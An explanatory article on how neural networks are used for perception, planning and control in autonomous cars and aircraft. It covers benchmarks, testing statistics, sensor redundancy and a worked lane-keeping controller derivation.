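# Learned perception and learned control in self-driving cars and autonomous aircraft

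## From sensor data to steering: the stages of an autonomous vehicle

An autonomous vehicle is a car, aircraft or other craft that can travel without a person operating its controls. It needs sensors, computers that use the sensor readings to decide where to go, and actuators that move the steering, brakes, engine or control surfaces. Engineers once wrote all of the software linking the sensors to the actuators by hand, as rules and equations. They have since replaced much of it with neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Neural networks now do nearly all of the work of recognising the vehicle's surroundings and a growing share of choosing its manoeuvres. The last step, moving the steering or control surfaces so that the vehicle follows the chosen path, still runs almost everywhere on equations written by engineers.

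The conventional design divides the work into stages that pass data to one another. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, call it the dominant design of more than two decades. Newer systems merge some of the stages but still do the same jobs, and the stage names remain the easiest way to describe what a given network does.

### A pedestrian steps off the kerb

A car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian steps into the road from between two parked vans 40 metres ahead. Autoware, an open-source driving system with detailed public documentation, illustrates how a self-driving car responds. Most of the rates below come from Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*, which lists values observed in 2023 while the software ran its tutorial. These values are not requirements, and they will differ in other cars.

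Sensing comes first. Cameras typically deliver 30 to 60 images a second, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) 10 to 20 scans, and radar 10 to 30, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025). According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, lidar captures three-dimensional shape, cameras capture street signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog or dust. Software that combines the sensors' data has to line up readings taken at different moments, which takes a little time.

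Perception turns these readings into a description of the scene. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* describes a detector that finds the position, shape and class of each object in a single frame. The default detector, a neural network called CenterPoint, covers a square reaching 76.8 metres from the car on every side. A tracker receives detections about 10 times a second, matches them from one frame to the next, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. It takes several frames to show that a person beside a van is moving into the road. A separate function maps blind spots from which somebody could emerge, such as the gap between the vans.

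Localisation runs alongside perception and works out where the car is. Autoware matches the lidar scan against a stored map about 10 times a second, and a filter turns the result into a position, orientation and velocity 50 times a second. Without localisation, the software could place the pedestrian 40 metres ahead of the bumper, but not in a particular lane on the map.

The prediction stage runs about 10 times a second. It predicts a path for each tracked object, usually covering the next several seconds. Autoware's default method uses the lanes in the map, and a learned model is also available. For the pedestrian, the important output is a path that crosses the car's lane.

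Planning receives those paths along with the car's position, the route and the state of any traffic lights. About 10 times a second, it produces a new trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. Here the trajectory might keep the car in its lane and stop it a few metres short of the pedestrian, or take it around the pedestrian if the next lane is free.

The control stage makes the car follow the planned trajectory. Autoware.Auto's *controller reference implementation* places the controller at the bottom of the planning stack. The controller compares the car's actual position and speed with the planned ones and issues steering, throttle and brake commands, about 33 times a second in Autoware. In the general pipeline that *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) describes, a drive-by-wire system then sends messages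 over the car's internal network to the electronic units that operate the brakes and steering. The controller has no part in the decision to stop, but if the road is wet and the car slows less than planned, it increases the braking.

A detection that just misses one 10 Hz cycle waits almost a tenth of a second for the next, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time. These waits can add up from stage to stage. If the total is large, the planner chooses a manoeuvre for a situation that has already passed. Autoware's tracker reduces the problem by projecting each object forward to the time the result is published.

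An aircraft on approach goes through much the same sequence. If it carries a forward-facing camera, perception finds the edges of the runway in each image, and localisation uses them to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the touchdown point, including how far it is from the centreline and the descent path. Prediction is simpler than on a street, because air traffic control keeps other aircraft at a distance. Planning sets the path down to the runway, or the climb away from it if the aircraft has to abandon the approach. Vehicle control moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder and sets the thrust. This innermost loop has to run fastest, commonly at tens of cycles a second or more, because a gust can disturb the aircraft's attitude in a fraction of a second, whereas its position relative to the runway changes more gradually.

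"Learned control" in the broad sense covers both planning and vehicle control. The two need separate names because engineers use learning to very different degrees in each. When people say that a network "controls" a car, they usually mean that it chooses the trajectory and that a few lines of conventional mathematics are used to calculate the steering.

### How the learned parts learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the network an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired output. The software then computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss before going on to the next example. Nobody decides what any individual weight should do. Three ways of training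 matter for vehicles, and they differ in where the desired output comes from.

In supervised learning, each example comes with the correct answer. Jahncke and Betz (2025), in *MIND-Stack*, trained a network to estimate the position and heading of a small-scale racing car on its track. They picked positions on a map, simulated the lidar scan the car would record at each one, and added noise. The network received the scan and an approximate previous position, and the loss was the average squared difference between its estimate and the true values. Pedestrian detectors learn the same way, from scans or images with the pedestrians already marked.

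Imitation learning trains a model to copy an expert's behaviour. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes PilotNet, a 2016 network that learned to steer from camera images and recordings of human driving, as the modern reference point for the method. Imitation learning is a form of supervised learning, but it deserves its own name because what the human did is not always correct. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* warns that a naive version may copy drivers who fail to halt at stop signs. Good drivers also rarely stray from their lane, so their recordings contain few examples of getting back into it, and a network that drifts a little can drift further.

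In reinforcement learning, the model acts without example answers to copy, usually in simulation, and training raises the probability of actions that earn a high reward. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's driving software this way, with rewards and penalties for its actions in simulation. The difficulty then lies in designing the reward. If the penalty for a near miss with a pedestrian is too small, the car will pass too close; if it is too large, the car may stop for everyone who stands near a kerb. Developers commonly use imitation first to get a competent baseline, then reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous events such as an abrupt cut-in, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. Imitation still plays the larger part in the research that Guan and colleagues survey.

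### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Training normally ends before the vehicle enters service, and the weights then stay fixed. This is called a frozen model. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls such a system "learned AI" and one that continues to change in operation "learning AI". The FAA's approach to approval depends on this distinction.

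Each car runs a frozen model between updates, however often they come. Talk of cars that "learn from the fleet" can obscure this. In the cycle that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the company collects unusual events from its cars, retrains the model and sends out a new version. Waymo releases an improved version only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

A frozen model can also respond to changing conditions. In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a learned controller that receives a running estimate of how far the vehicle's response departs from the expected one. The controller adjusts its commands as the estimate changes, while its weights stay fixed. From here on, "learned component" means a frozen one unless stated otherwise.

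### Replay tests and closed-loop tests

The cheapest way to test a driving model can hide its tendency to drift further from the lane. The test replays recorded data and compares the model's plan with what the human driver did, or checks the plan for collisions. Suppose the human in the recording braked for a pedestrian and the model's plan brakes half a second late. The next recorded image still comes from a car that braked in time, so the model starts every frame from a position that a competent driver reached. In a closed-loop test, the model's plan moves the car, so the delay carries over and the next image shows the pedestrian closer.

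Some tests combine recorded and simulated elements. *DriveE2E* (2025), a driving benchmark, sorts tests by what moves the other road users and where the tested car's observations come from. In a replay test, both the movements and the observations come from the recording. In a typical closed-loop test, an algorithm moves the other road users and a simulator generates the car's view. DriveE2E generates the view but moves the other road users along recorded paths. This can reveal whether a car wanders out of its lane, but not whether a pedestrian would step back.

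Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, gathered published results for models scored in both replay and closed-loop tests. The older replay measure, distance from the human's path, had no significant relation to closed-loop driving scores across seven models (the rank correlation was −0.36, and a useful error measure would be near −1). UniAD, a well-known research model, had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. A newer replay benchmark, NAVSIM, predicted closed-loop rankings far better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight models. Its score multiplies a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort by two gates, one for causing no collision and one for staying on the drivable surface. Even so, a very cautious model came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, where slow driving is penalized. Eight models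 is a small sample, and the correlation measures how similarly the two tests rank the models, not whether any of them drives well.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested six leading research models on ordinary turns at junctions. The four models with NAVSIM scores produced acceptable plans for 86–95% of its recorded turns. In closed-loop simulators built from real driving data, the six models passed 36% of turns on average and the best passed 68%, even under a more lenient rule. Most failures involved no other vehicle. Rotating the car four degrees toward a model's weak side at the entry to the junction made the model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed. Shifting the car sideways by five centimetres had almost no effect.

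The simulators account for some of the shortfall, since models did markedly better on the one their developers had used. But the recorded human drives passed 88–100% of the same turns. Retraining also suggests that the missing experience is a cause. Gao and colleagues took a lane-keeping network that passed 19% of turns in one simulator and retrained 5% of its weights on recorded driving, which raised its pass rate to 51%. They then let it drive, had a teacher label the right course from wherever it ended up, and trained on those labels as well, which raised the rate to 76%.

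### Learned, separate, trained together

People tend to confuse three questions about a driving system: whether a given part is learned or designed, whether it is a separate module with defined inputs and outputs, and whether the developers trained the parts together, so that an error in the driving adjusts all of them, or each on its own task. Much of the confusion comes from the phrase "end-to-end". It once meant a single network from camera to steering, but Guan and colleagues point out that it now includes systems with explicit objects, maps and candidate trajectories inside them. Waymo, for example, trains the parts of its commercial system jointly, but they still pass recognisable objects to one another.

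| System | Learned parts | Separate modules? | Trained together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware, default setup | Object detection; planning is rule-based | Yes | No |
| Autoware with its Diffusion Planner | Object detection and planning | Yes | No |
| MIND-Stack | Localisation; the steering law is designed | Yes | Yes |
| Single driving network in Autoware's roadmap | Everything from sensors to trajectory | No, apart from the controller | Yes, as far as the trajectory |
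| *Beyond Planning* | Perception, planning and vehicle control | Partly | Yes |

The first two rows differ in only one answer. Autoware's *Planning* explains that an operator can replace the rule-based planner with a learned one without changing the planning component's outputs. So the downstream controller needs no change.

MIND-Stack is the more surprising case, because half of it is a formula. The steering law of Jahncke and Betz is

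steering angle = *k*₁ × heading error + arctan(*k*₂ × sideways error ÷ speed),

with two constants, *k*₁ and *k*₂, that they set by hand in most of the experiments. Since the formula is smooth, it has a gradient like any network layer. They used a simple model of the car's motion to compute where the steering would take it over the next two hundredths of a second, measured the distance from the intended path, and sent the error back through the formula to the localisation network. A hand-written module and a learned one thus trained as a single system, with a readable position passing between them. In one experiment they trained the two constants too, so even the line between learned and designed can run through the middle of an equation.

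As a side effect, joint training taught the network to output whichever position made the controller steer well, even if it wasn't the car's true position. The output was still labelled "position", but it no longer reliably showed where the car was. Jahncke and Betz therefore ran an unchanged copy of the original network in parallel so that an engineer could see the car's actual position.

The single network in the fourth row has no perception module to inspect, but it does not control the vehicle directly. As is usual for "end-to-end" systems, it outputs a trajectory, which a conventional controller tracks. *Beyond Planning* identifies a problem with this design. Conventional controllers assume a smooth, feasible trajectory, and a learned planner may produce one with sudden jumps in speed. The paper instead trains a controller together with the planner, through a mathematical model of the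 vehicle, while keeping the planned route and target speed as explicit inputs. The controller also receives the planner's internal features, which is why the table gives only a partial yes for "separate module". The results so far are from simulation.

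## Why perception is learned

All five systems in the table above use a trained network to interpret sensor data, even MIND-Stack, whose steering law is a one-line formula. Engineers can write down how to steer toward a path, but not what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixels.

### A definition nobody can write

An engineer normally writes a designed component from a specification, which states what the component must output for every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. A camera image is a grid of brightness and colour values, and the same person produces a very different grid after turning sideways or opening an umbrella. A rule that looks for an upright shape with two legs would miss somebody in a long coat and accept a shop-window dummy. Salay and Czarnecki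 cite evidence that rules can only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that examples have to supply the rest.

"Pedestrian" is hard to define even in plain English. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and concludes that "person" is closer to what the engineers mean. The car also has to stop for someone in a wheelchair, who is not going on foot.

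People recognise pedestrians at a glance and rarely disagree about them, so they can label the examples that supervised learning needs. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe supervised learning as approximating a function that "cannot be easily implemented". Their example, from a joint project of the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, is a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. Engineers use networks to find runways for much the same reason.

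The labelled examples don't replace the missing specification, however, because a specification covers every input and a training set covers only the inputs that somebody collected. Salay and Czarnecki add that dangerous situations are rare and so tend to be scarce in the data, and that streets may change after training. They also worked out how much of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, would still apply. Without a specification, only about half of its recommended methods for verification and testing remain usable. If a specification exists but nobody can interpret the program, nearly all of the testing methods remain usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do, because these include reading through the code. A pedestrian detector has both problems. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, would also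 need a definition of "pedestrian".

Engineers can still specify much of what a detector must do without defining "pedestrian". *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes stating the range at which the system must detect a pedestrian, how quickly, and with how much uncertainty, for different levels of light and concealment. For example, the detector might be required to report anyone at least half visible within 60 metres in under 0.2 seconds. Testers could measure the distance and delay with instruments, but people would still have to decide which shapes in the test images were pedestrians.

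### What physics supplies

The argument covers recognition, and some of what a car needs to know about its surroundings does not depend on recognition. A typical lidar times a laser pulse on its way out and back, and the distance is half that time multiplied by the speed of light. A pulse that returns after 267 nanoseconds has hit something 40 metres away. Radar can measure speed through the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when the reflecting object is approaching or receding:

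frequency shift = 2 × closing speed ÷ wavelength.

At 77 GHz, a common frequency for car radar, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. The radar on a car approaching a parked van at 50 km/h therefore measures a Doppler shift of about 7,100 hertz. Neither formula needs training data, and both work for objects that nobody has labelled.

The Doppler shift gives only the speed along the line of sight, so a pedestrian crossing at right angles to the beam produces almost no shift. Radar waves that bounce off several surfaces can create ghost targets. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues this and many other faults for the three sensors. A single camera measures direction but not distance, so a network has to estimate the distance from how the scene looks. *CRAB* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) corrects such estimates with radar, whose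 distance readings are few but precise. A designed calculation thus supplies the distances and speeds, and the network groups the readings by object and identifies each object.

### Three sensors, one view from above

Current detectors commonly combine sensor data in a bird's-eye view, a map of the ground seen from above. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, built such a detector for bad weather, using a camera, a lidar and a "4D" radar, which measures height as well as distance, direction and speed.

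The more accurate of the two versions first divides the space ahead of the car, an area 72 metres long and 12.8 metres wide, into 38,400 columns. Each column is about 15 by 16 centimetres on the ground and 8 metres tall, and most are empty. The software sorts the lidar and radar returns into the columns, and a trained network converts them into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise what is in each place.

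Another network processes the camera image and produces 256 features for each small patch. A small network then rates each patch's reliability from 0 to 1, because snow or rain on the lens may hide part of the view. The software multiplies each patch's features by 0.2 + 0.8 × reliability, so the features of a patch rated 0 keep a fifth of their strength.

The system then maps the camera features from the image to the ground. An image patch has a direction but no measured distance, so a network estimates how likely each distance is and spreads the features along the line of sight, weighted by those probabilities. This puts the camera features on the same grid as the lidar and radar features, and further learned layers combine them. The last part of the network outputs boxes, each with a position, size, heading and confidence score.

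Nobody had labelled individual patches as reliable or not, so Park and colleagues labelled whole images as clean, partly obscured or fully obscured. They trained the system to make camera features resemble the lidar and radar features for the same spot in clean images and differ from them in fully obscured ones. They then used the degree of resemblance as the label for each patch when training the reliability ratings.

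Waymo's commercial cars use a similar component, a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time.

### Boxes, points, cells and tracks

Detection means drawing a box around each object. Roads, pavements and hedges don't fit into boxes, so many systems also use segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel or lidar point. Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into cells and marks each one as empty or filled, usually with a class as well. It can mark the space taken up by a fallen load even if the load matches none of the detector's classes. The grid in *RayOcc* (2026) is 100 metres long, 100 metres wide and 8 metres high, divided into 640,000 half-metre cells.

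The tracker is often a designed component, such as a filter that predicts where each object will appear next, and it can keep following an object through a few frames in which the detector misses it. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used this to find a detector's probable misses automatically, by looking for places where the tracker predicted an object but the detector reported none. The method can't reveal an object that the detector never found. Trackers can also lose information. Before the fatal Uber crash in Arizona in 2018, an object's history disappeared each time its class changed.

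### Precision, recall and overlap

Suppose a recording contains 200 pedestrians and a detector reports 190, of which 180 are real. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians it found, is 180 ÷ 200, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its reports that were right, is 180 ÷ 190, or about 95%. Developers can trade one for the other by changing the minimum confidence score for reporting an object. As *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) explains, a miss can keep the car from braking when it should, and a false alarm can make it brake unnecessarily. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall by averaging precision over recall levels, and mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over the object classes.

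These counts depend on the definition of a correct detection. One test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Seen from above, a car might be 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. If the predicted box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward, the boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6, which passes the common threshold of 0.5. A pedestrian's box might be only 60 centimetres on each side, and an error of 30 centimetres along one side lowers the IoU to one third, which fails.

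The nuScenes benchmark, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, avoids this by matching the centres of the boxes. As *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) describes the rule, the centres must lie within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of each other, and the score averages the results for the four distances. That is lenient for pedestrians, since 4 metres is wider than a traffic lane. The benchmark's overall score, NDS, therefore gives half its weight to mAP and half to five average errors, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as whether a car is parked:

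NDS = [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over the five errors] ÷ 10,

where any error above 1 counts as 1. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *BEVDilation*, report a mAP of 0.731 for their camera and lidar detector, and errors that add up to 1.115. The score is (3.655 + 3.885) ÷ 10, or 75.4%.

For segmentation and occupancy, IoU is the number of correct points or cells divided by the sum of the correct ones, the false alarms and the misses. With the pedestrian counts above, it would be 180 ÷ (180 + 10 + 20), or 86%. The mean over the classes is called mIoU. *GaussianOcc3D* (2026) reported a record in January on one occupancy benchmark for methods that combine sensors, and *FDR-Occ* (2026) reported results on two benchmarks in July.

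| Work | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Boxes for ten classes, nuScenes, cameras and lidar | 73.1% mAP |
| Lee and colleagues | Boxes for ten classes, nuScenes, cameras and radar | 54.0% mAP |
| Park and colleagues | Boxes for saloon cars in all weathers, K-Radar, three sensor types | 82.0% AP from above, 57.4% in three dimensions |
| *GaussianOcc3D* | Occupancy, Occ3D, several sensor types | 49.4% mIoU |
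| *FDR-Occ* | Occupancy, Occ3D-nuScenes and Occ3D-Waymo | 42.2% and 31.25% mIoU |

The scores are not comparable across tasks. Park and colleagues' two results come from the same detector, and the second is lower because the boxes must also match in height. Scores also differ widely between classes, which an average does not show. Zhang and colleagues' detector reaches 90.5% AP for pedestrians and 90.4% for cars, but 57.1% for bicycles and 39.1% for construction vehicles. One of the earlier methods compared in *FDR-Occ* scored 78% for road surface and 6.5% for "general object".

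Test data that overlaps with the training data can also inflate a score. In *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026) found that 44 of the 50 test frames in a public competition they entered were also in the released training and validation data, with their labels. Their detector scored 0.85 mAP. Training it more heavily on those 44 frames raised the score to 0.89, and pasting in the published labels raised it to 0.99. They reported the problem and kept the last result off the leaderboard.

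### Unfamiliar objects and confident mistakes

In a benchmark like nuScenes, the test scenes contain the same classes as the training scenes. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tested six segmentation networks that had learned 19 ordinary classes on scenes containing objects outside those classes. Of its 52 recorded drives, some of them at night or in rain or snow, 33 had such objects on or beside the road, including ladders, office chairs and shopping trolleys.

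A network has to flag unfamiliar objects without flagging everything else. When LIDO, the best of the six, was set to catch 95% of the lidar points on unfamiliar objects, it also flagged 33% of the points on ordinary ones, so a car that braked for every flag would hardly move. LIDO's mIoU for the 19 known classes also fell, from 58% on ordinary drives to 41% on the drives with unfamiliar objects, which also followed different routes. The other five networks' scores fell too. Adding cameras to one lidar network raised its score by 13 points on the ordinary drives but lowered it by almost 3 on the others, so the extra sensor did not reliably help. The networks judged one frame at a time, and a system that compared several frames might do better.

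The usual kind of network divides a total probability of 1 among the classes it knows, with no option for "none of these". *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that this can cause overconfident errors on unfamiliar objects. Yan and colleagues tested whether low confidence could be used to detect such objects. They measured how often a network was less confident about a point on an unfamiliar object than about a point on a familiar one, where guessing would give 50%. One network scored 79%. Another, P3Former, scored 26%, so it was usually more confident about the unfamiliar objects.

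To handle rare scenes, Waymo uses a second model with broader knowledge, adapted from Google's general-purpose model Gemini to interpret camera images. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. But Waymo also says that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, so the faster part of the system still has to detect obstacles such as a ladder in the lane.

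An attacker can also cause errors. Training uses a gradient to adjust a network's weights, and an attacker can use the gradient to find changes to the input that make the output wrong. Some attacks work on physical sensors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites, among other attacks, laser attacks on lidar detection and a 2021 paper on making an object invisible to camera and lidar together.

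### Misses that come in a row

Benchmarks usually score each frame separately, but a crash usually takes more than one bad frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car is in danger if the detector misses the same pedestrian in five consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, five frames last half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres.

If each miss is independent of the last, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. Suppose instead that one pedestrian in a hundred wears clothing that the detector never recognises, and that it finds everyone else in every frame. The miss rate is still 1% per frame, but the probability of five misses in a row is also 1%, a hundred million times higher. Real detectors fall somewhere between these cases. The second is often the better guide, because darkness, an odd posture or snow on the lens lasts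 much longer than a tenth of a second. The miss rate per frame does not indicate which case a detector is closer to.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested how missed detections affect driving by simulating a car that intermittently failed to detect the vehicle ahead. Collisions fell as the car detected the vehicle in more frames, but only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Errors in position can also add up. In an example from *The missing link* (2021), a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, so the system calculates the wrong speed and the vehicle turns left across the oncoming car's path.

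This also makes it harder to decide which errors to count. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) discusses whether a sensor that identifies an object in 59 of 60 frames has failed, and proposes counting only failures that could lead to a safety incident. By that standard, a single missed frame usually would not count, but never recognising a pedestrian would.

### How much testing a low failure rate needs

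The alternative to predicting the failure rate from individual frames is to drive and count the failures. Let *p* be the probability of a dangerous failure in one hour of driving. The probability of *N* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which for small *p* is very close to e⁻ᵖᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the tester needs a result that a system with rate *p* would produce at most 5% of the time:

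e⁻ᵖᴺ ≤ 0.05, so *N* ≥ −ln(0.05) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

For large aircraft, regulators use a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour as the benchmark for catastrophic failures. Showing by testing alone that a system meets it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure during the test raises this to about 4.7 billion hours. The result holds only for the version tested, in conditions like those of the test, so a retrained model needs either a new test or a good argument that the old one still applies.

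Cars need less testing, but still a great deal. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that drivers in Germany travel at least 250 million kilometres for each fatal accident they cause. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car matches that record would require driving 750 million kilometres without causing one. Waymo's 200 million miles are about 320 million kilometres, less than half that distance. The paper also estimates that testing perception separately would take 1.5 trillion labelled images if the car must be ten times as safe as a human driver and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. By its estimate, paying people Germany's minimum wage to label them would cost more than a trillion euros. Automatic labelling, which Waymo uses, is cheaper, but it could make the same mistakes as the detector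 under test.

### Two channels instead of one

Redundancy appears to make the required testing practical. Suppose a car has two separate sensing channels, one with cameras and the other with lidar and radar, and either can make it stop. The car misses a pedestrian only if both channels do. If the channels fail independently, each at a rate *p*, both fail together at a rate *p*². To meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each channel then needs a failure rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Verifying that takes roughly 100,000 hours of testing, which a test fleet can drive. Having two channels also causes more false alarms, since either can raise one.

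A detector that fuses all its sensors in one network, as Park and colleagues' does, has only one output and therefore only one channel to test, although its sensors may compensate for one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues for separate channels for this reason. If there is mud on the camera, a separate lidar and radar channel can keep the car driving safely.

The calculation depends on independence. Gottschalk and colleagues show how much by adding the correlation *ρ* between the two channels' failures, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide:

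system failure rate ≈ *ρp* + *p*².

With *ρ* = 0.01, a very weak correlation, the first term dominates. Two channels that each fail at 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour fail together at about 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 300 times the target. To meet the target, each channel would have to reach 10⁻⁷ and pass 30 million hours of testing. Redundancy would then reduce the testing about a hundredfold, compared with a factor of tens of thousands if the channels failed independently.

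Gottschalk and colleagues also measured the correlation between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. It was 0.71–0.74 when both networks had learned from the same images and 0.57–0.66 when they had learned from different ones. Giving them different architectures hardly changed it. Training them to make different mistakes could reduce it to zero, but made each network less accurate. Showing them three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors, helped more but did not make them independent. Cameras, lidar and radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the correlation in a car may be lower, but the experiments don't show by how much.

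Weather is one reason to expect sensor failures to be correlated. Snow can cover a camera lens while it also thins out lidar and radar returns. The lidar and radar detector that Park and colleagues started from scored 77.5% AP overall but 53.8% in heavy snow, and adding the camera with its reliability ratings raised the heavy-snow score only to 60.4%. Tests that ignore this correlation can overstate how well a system copes with sensor failures. *ModalPatch* (2026) tests detectors by removing camera and lidar inputs at random and independently. If each is missing 10% of the time, both are missing in 1% of frames, whereas a snowstorm that disabled both sensors 10% of the time would leave the car without either one ten times as often.

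Measuring the correlation precisely enough to rely on it is no easier than testing the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues' formula gives about 2.7 billion hours of observations for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, even if the true correlation were zero. Engineers who want credit for redundancy therefore have to argue from what causes each part to fail. Mud on a camera lens doesn't affect the radar, but two networks trained on the same recordings may both fail to recognise the same pedestrian.

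## Vehicle control: designed laws and learned ones

A vehicle controller has to keep the vehicle close to its planned trajectory without jerking it about. An engineer can specify this task in one sentence, whereas nobody can specify a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The physics is well understood, and the controller needs only a handful of numbers, while a camera image contains millions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the motion of an F-16 fighter with eight numbers: three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor, which is the g-force that the pilot feels. With equations this small, engineers can often prove that errors die away, whatever the starting position in the model.

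### Keeping a car in its lane

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight lane at speed *v*. Let *y* be its distance to the left of the lane centre, *ψ* the angle by which it points to the left of the lane, *L* the distance between its axles, and *δ* the angle of its front wheels, also positive to the left. For small angles, measured in radians,

*y*′ = *vψ* and *ψ*′ = (*v*/*L*)*δ*,

where the prime marks a rate of change per second. A car that points left drifts left, and turning the front wheels swings the car round, more slowly if the car is long. A simple controller steers in proportion to both errors:

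*δ* = −*k*₁*y* − *k*₂*ψ*.

The *k*₁ term steers the car back towards the centre, and the *k*₂ term straightens it on the way. If *k*₂ were zero, the car would weave from side to side for ever. Combining the three equations gives

*y*″ + (*vk*₂/*L*)*y*′ + (*v*²*k*₁/*L*)*y* = 0.

The solutions are built from terms of the form eˢᵗ, where *t* is time and *s* satisfies

*s*² + (*vk*₂/*L*)*s* + *v*²*k*₁/*L* = 0.

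Engineers call the two values of *s* the poles. The error decays if both have a negative real part and grows if either has a positive real part.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with axles 2.8 metres apart, *k*₁ = 0.007 and *k*₂ = 0.28, the equation becomes *s*² + 2*s* + 1 = 0, or (*s* + 1)² = 0, so both poles lie at −1 per second. A car that starts half a metre left of centre and parallel to the lane follows *y* = 0.5(1 + *t*)e⁻ᵗ. It is 37 centimetres from the centre after one second, 20 after two and 2 after five, and it never crosses the centre. The first steering command is only 0.2 degrees.

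The same equation implies that the controller is stable at every forward speed if the gains *k*₁ and *k*₂ are positive. The two poles add up to −*vk*₂/*L* and multiply to *v*²*k*₁/*L*. With positive gains and the car moving forward, the sum is negative and the product is positive, which is possible only if both poles have negative real parts. A learned controller might steer just as well, but it would replace a two-term formula with thousands of weights, and this proof would no longer apply.

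If the steering is misaligned by a tenth of a degree, the car above settles 25 centimetres from the centre, where the *k*₁ term cancels the misalignment. Practical controllers usually need a third term, proportional to the accumulated error, to remove such an offset. Adding it makes the law a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative), a very common type of designed controller. The law already had the derivative part, because *vψ* is the car's sideways speed. A gain above 0.014 on the new term would make this loop unstable.

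### Delay, tyre slip and stability margins

The proof covers only the equations, which leave out delay, among other things. The controller receives a position that is already slightly old, and the steering motor takes time to turn the wheels. At 20 m/s, the two-term law becomes unstable if the total delay exceeds about 0.65 seconds, in which time the car travels 13 metres. This distance limit is the same at any speed, so at 40 m/s the delay limit falls to 0.32 seconds. With a fixed delay of 0.3 seconds, the car would weave more and more widely above about 155 km/h, even though the simple model is stable at every speed. Engineers avoid this by reducing the gains as speed rises. At 40 m/s, *k*₁ = 0.00175 and *k*₂ = 0.14 put the poles back at −1 per second and restore the 0.65-second limit.

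Stability margins are standard measures of this tolerance. When a car weaves steadily from side to side, the controller measures the weave and steers against it. If the car's response is too strong and comes too late, it adds to the weave instead of cancelling it. The gain margin is the factor by which the response could strengthen before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could have before becoming unstable, measured as an angle in which 360 degrees is one full cycle of the weave.

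For the car at 20 m/s, the critical weave takes about three seconds and the phase margin is 76 degrees, or about a fifth of a cycle, so the loop can tolerate 0.65 seconds of added delay. If the loop already has a 0.1-second delay, the gain margin is about 7.7, so the steering could act seven times as strongly as the model predicts without destabilising the car. Aircraft flight-control designers commonly ask for a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees.

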